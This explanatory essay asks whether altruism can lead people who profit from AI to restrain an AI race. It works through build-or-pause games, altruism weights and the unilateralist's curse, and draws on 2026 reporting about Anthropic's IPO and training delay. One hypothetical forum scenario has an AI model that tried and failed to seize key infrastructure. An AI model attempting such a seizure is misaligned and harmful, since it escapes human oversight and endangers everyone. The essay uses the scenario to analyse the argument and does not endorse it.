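# Can appeals to shared altruism bring those who profit from AI to cooperate against catastrophe?

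## The question, the actors and the basic game

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release more capable systems, and a fairly small number of people profit greatly when the companies move quickly. Many of these people also say they fear that the systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Scholars call this danger existential risk. Whether concern for others can make the people who profit hold back involves both ethics and game theory.

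A company might be slightly ahead of its rivals, with leaders who believe their next model has, say, a one in twenty chance of causing disaster for everyone. If they wait, they lose revenue and perhaps the lead, and a rival may build the same thing anyway. The question is whether concern for other people will make them wait.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to this description. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), as putting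 the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These figures cover AI as a whole, so they don't directly measure the risk from one model. Yet Anthropic also told investors that its success depends in large part on having the best models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights this tension.

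### Who gains, and what waiting would cost them

A near-term beneficiary is a person, company or government that gains money, power or standing from deploying AI soon. Anthropic's stock-market listing quantified several of these stakes.

For the company, waiting is costly mostly because its products have short lives. Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, roughly $10 billion more than a month earlier, and models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public*. A developer that skipped a generation would soon be selling only models more than six months old, which now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. It would also still owe money for computing power. Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of it, and Mills notes that some of these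 contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, so charities would bear most of their financial loss from a pause. The founders themselves would mainly give up influence over how the technology develops. They could also order a pause without being outvoted by outside shareholders, because a single share gives them 50.1% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*.

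Staff have smaller fortunes at stake. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees own about $232 billion of equity, an average of $44 million each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings vary widely. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. More than half of their holdings will therefore depend on the share price for longer than that.

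Some of Anthropic's investors also profit from demand for computing power. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or rent out computing power, put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside the public offering. A long pause would hurt both the value of their shares and their orders. Google is a partial exception, since it sells rival models and would pick up some of the customers Anthropic lost.

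Governments stand to lose ground to their rivals. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", Axios reported. Someone who believes that will find almost any delay unacceptable unless the other side delays too.

### Everyday safety and the decisive moment

AI companies can recover most of the cost of much of their safety work. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring during 2026 and began moving more than 100 others. That is a real expense, but managers can reverse the move in a later quarter, and the spending may even be profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a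 responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. Such spending is weak evidence of altruism, because a purely commercial manager might approve it.

A decisive moment is a choice between restraint and pressing ahead that is costly and hard to reverse, and that may leave rivals no later chance to respond. Because restraint is costly, commercial interest cannot explain it. The lack of a later chance matters just as much. Firms in ordinary markets often behave decently towards one another because they will meet again and can retaliate, but a company cannot retaliate once a rival has built an unbeatable system. In an interview for Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, also places the test of Anthropic's public-benefit pledge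 at the point when that benefit "becomes costly".

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong worked through a fictional example in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*. Anthropic has a two-month lead, its safety researchers confirm that a new model is dangerous, and the company stops. It then loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day, or about $120 billion if the pause uses up the whole lead. The staff, under enormous pressure, try the cheapest fixes first. The example shows how a company might formally keep its promise while the cost of pausing weakens the promise's substance.

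The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 falls somewhere between routine spending and a decisive moment. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so its owners took no immediate loss, whatever moved the price. Amodei has been calling since September for the whole industry to slow down, and he writes that his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise leaves open what the company would do if the chance of disaster were one in twenty. A month before the delay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that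 Anthropic would not on its own adopt pacing (deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up).

### Three motives that are easy to confuse

Talk of a shared fate tends to run together three reasons for holding back, and only two of them are altruistic.

The wish to survive is a selfish motive that everyone shares. The forum post *We're all in this together* appeals to this motive: if AI kills everyone, the leaders of AI companies die too, and if AI creates a utopia, they live in it with the rest of us. Even an executive who cared about nobody else would therefore have a reason to be careful. How careful depends on what the executive hopes to gain from taking the risk, which with AI might include a much longer life.

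Altruism towards others now alive means counting their gains and losses as well as one's own. Economists describe its strength with an altruism weight, which is 0 for someone who ignores another person's gains and losses and 1 for someone who counts them equally with their own. Concern for the sick can give people a reason to speed up AI development as well as a reason for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that opened his campaign for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

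Philosophers distinguish a person-affecting view, which counts only what is good or bad for particular people (here, those now alive), from an impersonal view, which also counts the value of future lives that may never exist. On the impersonal view, extinction destroys everything that would have come afterwards, so a few years' delay seems a small loss by comparison, provided that the delay doesn't itself add to the danger.

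Two imaginary cases separate the motives. In the first, the executive has a bunker that would certainly keep them alive and comfortable through the catastrophe. They no longer share the common interest in survival, but both kinds of altruism remain. In the second, the catastrophe harms nobody alive but leaves humanity unable to have children. Most of the remaining objection would then come from concern for the future, though many living people would also grieve.

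Whether a leader's restraint is evidence of altruism depends on the motive. Holding back out of fear of dying shows prudence, while holding back against one's own interest, after reasoning that others will be better off, shows rational altruism. The same distinction applies in international relations. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), bases its case for cooperation on each state's self-interest and does not require states to take humanity's perspective.

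### The build-or-pause game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, models the AI race as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player either builds the most advanced AI now or pauses. The first system decides the outcome, because it can defeat any later system or stop anyone from building one. But its builder may lose control of it, and then both players suffer the catastrophe.

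The game depends on four quantities, shown here with illustrative values: the value of winning (W = 1), the value of losing to a rival who keeps control of its AI (L = −1), the value of a catastrophe (D = −9), and the chance that building ends in a catastrophe (q = 5%). With these values, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a ratio the post's author considers conservative. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The four possible payoffs follow.

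- **Build while the rival pauses.** The builder wins with a chance of 95% and meets catastrophe with a chance of 5%: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.
- **Both pause.** Nothing happens: 0.
- **Both build.** Winning and losing are equally likely and average out to 0, which leaves only the catastrophe: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−9) = −0.45.
- **Pause while the rival builds.** The player who pauses loses the race or shares in the catastrophe: 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−9) = −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.4.

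With A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **A builds** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.5 by building and 0 by pausing. If B builds, A gets −0.45 by building and −1.4 by pausing. Building is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both build and get −0.45 each, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defenders of racing usually describe the situation this way, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects their conclusion, reconstructs their case as this game.

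Building improves A's position by 0.5 when B pauses and by 0.95 when B builds, so the fear of falling behind is almost twice as strong an incentive as the hope of winning. The two sides' payoffs add up to −0.9 whether one side builds or both do, because winning and losing cancel out and only the risk of catastrophe changes the joint total.

The game makes several simplifications, which affect its results in different directions. The table leaves out people outside the two companies, although they would suffer the catastrophe too. The players' payoffs include their own interest in survival, through D, but altruism has to be added. The game also keeps q the same whether one side builds or both do, whereas *Against racing to AGI* bases its case on the assumption that racing raises the risks. Amodei objects to any fixed q. He argues that careful developers can make the danger much smaller, and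 that it is a mistake to picture a roll of dice with set odds. The game values mutual restraint at 0, but it is worth more if a pause gives safety researchers time to lower q before anyone builds, and less if people die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have cured. Real rivals also start from unequal positions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states of unequal strength and find conditions in which the leader does best to pause while the laggard does best to race.

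### Stag hunts and deadlocks

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters: T (temptation) for pressing ahead alone, R (reward) for mutual restraint, P (punishment) for pressing ahead together, and S (the sucker's payoff) for holding back alone. In the build-or-pause game, T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −0.45 and S = −1.4. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S.

In a stag hunt, R > T ≥ P > S. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and pressing ahead if the other presses ahead. The post's example is nuclear war between two countries that can both hit back after an attack. If neither strikes, each gets 0. If one strikes first, it suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the other gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Neither country wants to start this war,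 but a country that expects an attack would rather fire first.

Whether T or R is larger makes a large practical difference. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and either side will choose restraint if it has assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other side will hold back. Assurance is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma above, because a player who knows that the rival will pause still gains 0.5 by building. The build-or-pause game becomes a stag hunt once q is high enough.

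Deadlock is the third type, with T > P > R > S. Both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate about. The build-or-pause game can also produce Deadlock. Suppose losing is half as bad as winning is good (L = −0.5) and q is 1%. A company then gets 0.9 if it builds alone, about 0.16 if both build, 0 if both pause and about −0.59 if it pauses alone. Two companies with these payoffs would turn down an enforceable agreement to stop, even one that cost nothing to police, while bystanders who shared the danger but not the winnings might badly want it.

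The same ordering appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. A single round is a deadlock, with payoffs T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything over the whole race, and once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two players who always choose safety do better than two who never do. The game a player seems to be in can therefore depend on how far ahead that player looks.

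### Four views

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what would make the beneficiaries hold back. Some think leaders who understood the danger would stop voluntarily, because they share everyone's fate and wish nobody harm. Others think self-interest is enough, because if the risk is high enough, each side does best by pausing when it trusts the other to pause. A less hopeful view is that interests diverge, and that people who stand to gain a great deal soon can rationally accept a risk that the rest of humanity would refuse. Still others think only binding rules, together with payments to those who lose by them, will keep companies and governments from pressing ahead when stopping matters.

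## The view that common fate and goodwill are enough

People who hold the most hopeful of these views point out that no leader of an AI company wants to die or to kill anyone. If these leaders are steering towards a catastrophe, they must have made a mistake, which argument can correct.

The LessWrong essay built around the phrase "We're all in this together" is the purest statement of this view. Its author grants that power and economics seem to have decided most of history, but thinks AI is an exception because almost everything now depends on whether people learn to align a superintelligence before they learn to build one. If they do, everyone gets a utopia, and if they don't, everyone dies. The author thinks the leaders who make the bad outcome more likely are "not evil people trying to kill everyone" but have misjudged which outcome they are helping to bring about, so the remaining work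 is "a matter of explaining, not of defeating".

Besides appealing to decency, the author argues that a fortune would be useless after extinction and also in a utopia, where the head of OpenAI would live no better than anyone else. On this view, money and position are now useful only for influencing which problem people solve first, and a leader who understood this would use them for alignment.

In the build-or-pause game, this view amounts to denying that winning is better than losing. Suppose losing to a rival is worth as much as winning, 1 each, and the chance of catastrophe is still 5%. Each player then gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5 whoever builds, so neither has a reason to build first. If a few years of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe to 2%, waiting would be worth 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8 to each, minus whatever they lose by delaying. Even selfish players would wait if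 that loss were less than 0.3. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that losing would leave them only slightly worse off than winning. Scott Bessent plainly doesn't believe this, since he said that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead.

A 2024 forum post by a trainee AI safety researcher applies the same view to an imagined meeting of Alphabet's board. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, is preparing a training run that its staff expect to be the last before human-level AI. A model has already tried and failed to seize key infrastructure, so everyone can see that the danger is real. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls the meeting and explains the situation. The trainee expects the directors to stop, whatever their rivals do, because carrying on would very probably kill them along with everyone else. More generally, the trainee claims that every leading laboratory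 would leave the race if all its decision-makers thought the next step was nearly certain to destroy humanity.

That seems right, but mainly because the scenario makes catastrophe nearly certain. If the chance of catastrophe is 95%, a company whose rival is building gains only 0.05 by building too, compared with 0.95 when the chance is 5%. Almost any scruple would outweigh so small a gain. Fear and goodwill would both lead the board to stop, so the scenario can't be used to separate their effects. At 5%, the directors could accept the estimate, wish nobody harm and still vote to continue because they expect a rival to win otherwise. The author concedes that no real board will ever see the consequences so clearly, and proposes working to give directors and investors better information. Amodei's public estimate of the danger is far below near certainty.

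### What a shared aim can do

The philosophical support for this view comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit calls a theory about how to act directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Self-interest is self-defeating in this way in every prisoner's dilemma.

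A theory that gives everybody the same aim cannot fail in this way. If the group's acts together produce the best outcome by that shared standard, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so every member has followed the theory. Tilley (1999) makes the same point in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* by comparing how the players rank the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player's favourite outcome is the other's least favourite. Two people who want exactly the same thing rank the outcomes in the same order, so they can't be in a prisoner's dilemma.

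Parfit himself notes that a shared aim may fail to direct people towards the best outcome, even though it never directs them away from it. Tilley gives a case in which selfishness does better. Two players get $9 each if their choices match, and if their choices differ, one gets $10 and the other nothing. The payoffs give selfish players the same obvious choice, so they reliably collect $9 each. Players who give equal weight to themselves and each other see two equally good ways to match and have no rational basis for picking one, so they may fail to match.

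Parfit's result also needs everyone to share the aim. *Reasons and Persons* observes that most everyday dilemmas survive if we replace "what is better for himself" with "what is better for himself, or his family, or those he loves". A chief executive devoted to 5,000 employees and a minister devoted to a country are both altruists of a sort, but they can still end up in a race that ruins both. *How Agent Neutral Principles Fail in Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that in a large class of dilemmas, a group with a shared aim can do no better than a group without one if even one other person involved doesn't share it. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, also challenges the core result, arguing against Parfit that morality is sometimes self-defeating in this sense.

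### Caring about the rival

Real leaders presumably fall somewhere between complete selfishness and a perfectly shared aim. To see what partial altruism achieves, let each player in the build-or-pause game add the rival's payoff to their own, multiplied by an altruism weight *a*. If A builds while B pauses, A gets 0.5 and B gets −1.4, so A now values that outcome at 0.5 − 1.4*a*. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

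| A's choice | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −1.4 + 0.5*a* |
| **Build** | 0.5 − 1.4*a* | −0.45 − 0.45*a* |

If the rival pauses, pausing beats building when 0.5 − 1.4*a* is below 0, so *a* must exceed 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.36. A leader who gives the rival's losses a bit more than a third of the weight of their own would not exploit the rival's restraint.

If the rival builds, pausing is better only when −1.4 + 0.5*a* is greater than −0.45 − 0.45*a*. This requires *a* > 1, meaning the leader would have to care more about the rival than about themselves. A leader who cared equally about both would be indifferent, because their combined payoff is the same whether or not the leader also builds.

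The exact value of 0.36 is not very reliable, since it comes from made-up payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* tells readers to pay attention only to the order of the numbers in its own table, and the same applies here. The threshold of 1 is much more reliable because it holds for any values of winning, losing and disaster, as long as adding a second builder doesn't change the chance of catastrophe.

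An altruism weight between 0.36 and 1 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At a weight of 0.5, pausing is better than building by 0.2 if the rival pauses, but worse by 0.475 if the rival builds. The leader should pause only if the chance that the rival will pause is above 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70%. The same calculation for other weights shows how far goodwill can substitute for assurance that the rival will pause.

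| Altruism weight | How sure a leader must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certainty is not enough |
| 0.4 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 23% |

A moderately kind leader still needs to be very sure that the rival will cooperate, and the rival is making the same calculation. Each must therefore judge how altruistic the other is and how altruistic the other believes them to be. Competitive pressure makes this confidence harder to keep. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players moved towards unsafe choices when they fell behind.

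Parfit thought people could supply the missing assurance by being trustworthy. Each promises to hold back if all the others make the same promise, and the agreement takes effect because everyone knows that everyone keeps promises. He also warned that people who are merely reluctant to free-ride will do their share once they know that others will, but their reluctance cannot create that knowledge. Most AI leaders who say they would slow down if everyone did are expressing this reluctance.

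The table assumes that a second builder adds no danger, and the result changes a lot without that assumption. If one builder brings a 5% chance of catastrophe and two racing builders bring 10%, each now gets −0.9 when both build. A company that joins the race improves its own position from −1.4 to −0.9, a gain of 0.5, while its rival's falls from 0.5 to −0.9, a loss of 1.4. The threshold against a building rival therefore drops from 1 to about 0.36, the same as against a pausing one. Above that threshold, a leader should pause whatever the rival does, so it needs no assurance. People who rely on goodwill would do well to put more effort into showing that racing itself is dangerous than into appealing for kindness.

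### Caring about everyone else

The people with the most at stake neither own nor work for either company. A player who cares about them will count the catastrophe as worse than −9, so suppose it is −24. Building while the rival pauses is then worth 0.95 − 1.2 = −0.25. Both building is worth −1.2 to each, and pausing while the rival builds is worth −0.95 − 1.2 = −2.15. Both players now prefer mutual restraint, worth 0, to any other outcome, and the game is a stag hunt even if the companies care nothing for each other.

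A player needs very little concern for each person to go from −9 to −24. If each of the roughly eight billion other people on Earth would lose as much as the player, a weight of about one five-billionth on each of them makes up the difference. This is probably the best argument for the hopeful view. But it assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of people at risk, and few people feel a billion times worse about a billion deaths than about one.

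Even unlimited concern for the public would not make a company pause while a rival builds, if a second builder leaves the danger unchanged. The public faces the same 5% risk either way, and joining still improves the company's payoff from −2.15 to −1.2, the same gain of 0.95 as before. Concern for the public helps only if racing raises the risk, but then it helps a great deal. With a catastrophe valued at −24, pausing alone becomes the better choice once a second builder would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 9%.

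Third parties would also gain from AI that works. Leaders who talk about curing diseases, as Amodei does, may sincerely care about those gains, apart from any hope of living longer themselves. Suppose a player values the benefits to others of successful AI at 0.5, which is small beside a catastrophe of −24. Building against a pausing rival is now worth 0.95 × 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.225, which is better than mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If the benefits to others are worth 1.5, both building gives each player 0.95 × 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.225, while both pausing gives 0. The game is then a deadlock, in which both players prefer racing to mutual restraint because of the benefits to others.

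A defender of restraint can answer that a pause only postpones the cures, so the calculation should count just what people lose through the delay. That loss would be a small fraction of the total for a six-month pause, but it might be most of the total for a pause that lasts until somebody proves AI safe. People who agree on every moral question can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect it to last for different lengths of time.

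### How much do people care about strangers?

Charitable giving is a rough measure of goodwill. Individual Americans gave 1.7% of their disposable income in 2025, down from peaks of 2.4% in 2000 and 2005, according to *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026).

Great wealth does not seem to make much difference to this. Forbes (2025) put the lifetime giving of the richest Americans at 4.6% of their wealth, down from 5% the year before, and found that 40% of them had given away less than 1%. Fortune (2025) reported that billionaires gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, or 3.25% of their wealth. The Giving Pledge is a public promise to give away at least half of one's fortune in life or by will, and only nine of the 256 people who signed it had followed through.

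To turn such figures into an altruism weight, suppose that a dollar does fifty times as much good for a poor family as for a rich donor. A donor who weighted the family's welfare at 0.36 of their own would value giving the dollar eighteen times as much as keeping it, and would keep giving until their wealth had shrunk a great deal. Hardly anyone does this, which, taken at face value, suggests that most people's weight for strangers is far below the 0.36 that the basic game requires. The game also applies this weight to a rival company or country, and many leaders may feel less warmth toward a rival than toward a poor family.

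There are several reasons not to take it at face value. Refusing to give is different from being willing to harm. Many people who would never donate a tenth of their income would also never impose a one in twenty chance of death on a stranger for money, and a developer who presses ahead imposes that sort of risk.

Donors can also leave it to others to give. The same article on American giving cites a 2023 survey of former donors with household incomes above $70,000, in which 59% agreed that others with much more money should give instead. The leaders of the two or three most advanced AI companies can't reasonably think their choice makes no difference, but they do argue that it makes none while their rivals carry on.

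The wealth figures leave out money that people intend to give later. Bequests came to $62 billion in 2025, about a tenth of all American giving, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but that wouldn't show up in the figures until they gave it. A founder's shares also often carry control of the company, which makes them harder to give away than cash.

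Averages also hide differences between people. Warren Buffett has given away $64.8 billion, while several billionaires on the Forbes list admit they have given nothing. Chakraborty (2023) found a similar spread in laboratory games, where 6% to 20% of players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length behaved like altruists. A race among a handful of companies depends on who runs them, and the table of confidence levels suggests that the least altruistic leader matters most, because the others have to worry about that leader.

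### Altruists who disagree about the danger

Two leaders can care equally about humanity and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both value a catastrophe at −24 and the benefits to others at 0.5. One thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and so values both companies building at 0.475 − 1.2 = −0.725. The other thinks it is 2% and gets 0.49 − 0.48 = 0.01, which is slightly better than pausing. The second leader will build in good conscience, and more goodwill won't settle the dispute because they disagree about the risk.

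Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this problem gets worse as the number of altruists grows. They consider a group of people who all want only the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, everyone suffers the harm even if only the most optimistic member overestimates its value enough to act.

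If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges the step to be good, then the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that nobody is selfish or biased, that the step's true value is −1, and that people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is 29% with two people, 50% with four, and 58% with five.

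The paper's historical examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody because he thought it a threat to mankind. After the war broke out, he feared a German bomb and decided that disclosure was in the public interest. He told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

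Pauses that need everyone's consent have the same problem in reverse. Any one party can block a treaty, so whether it happens depends on the party that most overestimates the downsides of restraint.

Bostrom and his co-authors offer remedies that suit people of goodwill. Members of a group can pool their evidence, and each can also correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the step would be worth if they were the most optimistic person in the group. When the true values of possible steps vary about as widely as people's errors, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. In the example with four people, this rule would cut the chance of the harmful step from 50% to about 9%. Under the paper's principle of conformity, people should become less willing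 to act alone, by about enough to cancel the curse.

This reply depends on everyone following it, including people who feel sure of their own judgement. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right. In AI, the dissenter might be a company that builds when the others think it reckless, and its leaders will very likely compare themselves to those people.

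On the common-fate essay's view, such disagreements would be mistakes that better explanations can clear up. One commenter doubted that this could work in time. The commenter argued that until the evidence settles whether people can control advanced AI, governments have to allow for the possibility that whoever controls it first will dominate the rest. The commenter also warned that telling officials a superintelligence could overthrow governments within hours might backfire, because it "sounds like a weapon you had better get immediately".

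### Altruists who won't punish

Economists have found reasons to doubt that goodwill even makes an agreement easier to keep. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists are open to exploitation and have trouble enforcing agreements, because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal. Povey (2010), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, argues that altruists feel less temptation to harm others, which supports cooperation, but are also less willing to punish. A fine also hurts them less if the money goes to people they care about.

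Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model a group whose members each contribute between 0 and 1 to a shared project and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. Members are motivated by unconditional altruism, *a*, and by reciprocity, *r*, which makes them value others more if they contribute a lot and want to hurt them if they contribute little. They stop punishing anyone whose contribution reaches (*r* − *a*) ÷ 2*r*. With *r* at 0.5, a group without altruism punishes contributions below 0.5. Raising altruism to 0.2 lowers that threshold to 0.3, and at 0.5 members don't punish even someone who contributes nothing.

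Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment. More altruism weakens that punishment, so contributions fall. Above that range people contribute because they care, and contributions rise again. Hwang and Bowles cite experimental evidence that altruism weakens punishment. In one experiment with American students, people whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing, which is a small effect.

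I doubt it carries over intact to AI.

The altruism in the model extends to everyone in the group, including cheats. But a company that breaks a pause endangers billions of people outside the race, so someone who cares about all of them has a strong reason to punish it. Timing is a bigger difficulty. Retaliation would come too late, so the company has to believe the threat beforehand for it to work.

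Two commenters on the common-fate essay disagreed on this point. One held that a government worried enough to ban advanced AI at home would also risk a nuclear exchange to stop another country from building it, and that the other country would see this and comply. The other replied that such a threat is hard to believe, because a strike would mean death within hours, while backing down would leave some chance that the AI turns out to be controllable or weak. The second argument becomes more convincing as a government places more value on the lives on both sides.

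### Whose future?

Nearly everyone can agree that they don't want to die, but they may still disagree about what should happen if they survive. The commenter who wrote the longest reply to the common-fate essay accepts that nobody wants extinction but rejects the idea of a utopia for all. The commenter points out that alignment in the narrow sense makes an AI do what its developers intend, and that most people's ideal societies, through history and today, would be miserable or deadly for many others. The commenter adds that no company, government or voting procedure could be trusted to choose for everyone.

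The essay anticipates part of this. It grants that the details of utopia depend on who launches the aligned AI, but argues that readers would be very happy with any version now on offer, and that nearly all of the possible loss comes from everyone dying. That may be true if the people running today's leading companies launch it, but it is much harder to believe of every government that might take over such a project.

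Altruism can make this disagreement more dangerous. Suppose a leader believes that a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny, and values it at −5 because of the harm to everyone who would live under it. If the other values stay as in the basic game, pausing while the rival builds is worth 0.95 × (−5) − 0.45 = −5.2. Joining the race gives each side an even chance of winning and is worth 0.95 × (−2) − 0.45 = −2.35. The gain from joining is 2.85, three times what it was for a leader who worried only about their own defeat. A leader who races to save the world from a rival may be harder to dissuade than one who races for money.

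The commenter still thought cooperation was possible on a narrower basis. Countries could agree to ban the development of human-level AI while still pursuing medicine and other technologies, since even people who can't agree on a utopia mostly prefer the present world to sudden death. Such a ban requires much less shared altruism than a joint project to build a good superintelligence. But it doesn't settle the dispute over values, so each side would have a reason to spend the ban preparing for the day it ends.

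## The view that self-interest is enough

Some people who want AI developers to slow down think goodwill isn't needed. They reason that a selfish executive would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so if the danger is large enough and rivals hold back too, it is in the executive's interest to hold back. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a group of philosophers argues that under certain conditions a halt to superintelligence serves a state's own interest and is "not a moral concession".

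Katja Grace, who has argued for years that the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, compares it to cities racing to bring wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. A city that thinks its horse probably holds agents has little to gain from owning the biggest horse.

Company leaders sometimes talk this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach.

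### The risk at which the game changes

In the build-or-pause game, a selfish player whose rival pauses gets 0 by pausing too, so the player is indifferent between pausing and building when

(1 − q) × W − q × |D| = 0,

where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. Solving for q gives the critical risk:

q* = W ÷ (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the critical risk and a stag hunt above it. The critical risk depends only on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. It is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

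*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a defender of racing, as writing that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, that is true only for someone who thinks extinction would be at most as bad as victory would be good.

The harm from losing the race, L, doesn't appear in the formula because a player can lose only if the rival builds, and the formula compares two outcomes in which the rival pauses. Two leaders who agree about W and D therefore have the same critical risk, even if one fears losing much more than the other.

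A leader's fear of losing affects how much assurance it needs, because the rival might build. The numbers below are for a selfish player with the payoffs of the basic game.

| Chance of catastrophe | Payoff from building while the rival pauses | How sure a player must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 15% | −0.5 | 63% |
| 20% | −1 | 44% |
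| 25% | −1.5 | 33% |

If the player thinks losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 15% risk rises from 63% to 84%. The critical risk is still 10%. Someone who fears a rival's victory could sincerely want mutual restraint and still race, because they aren't confident enough that the rival will hold back.

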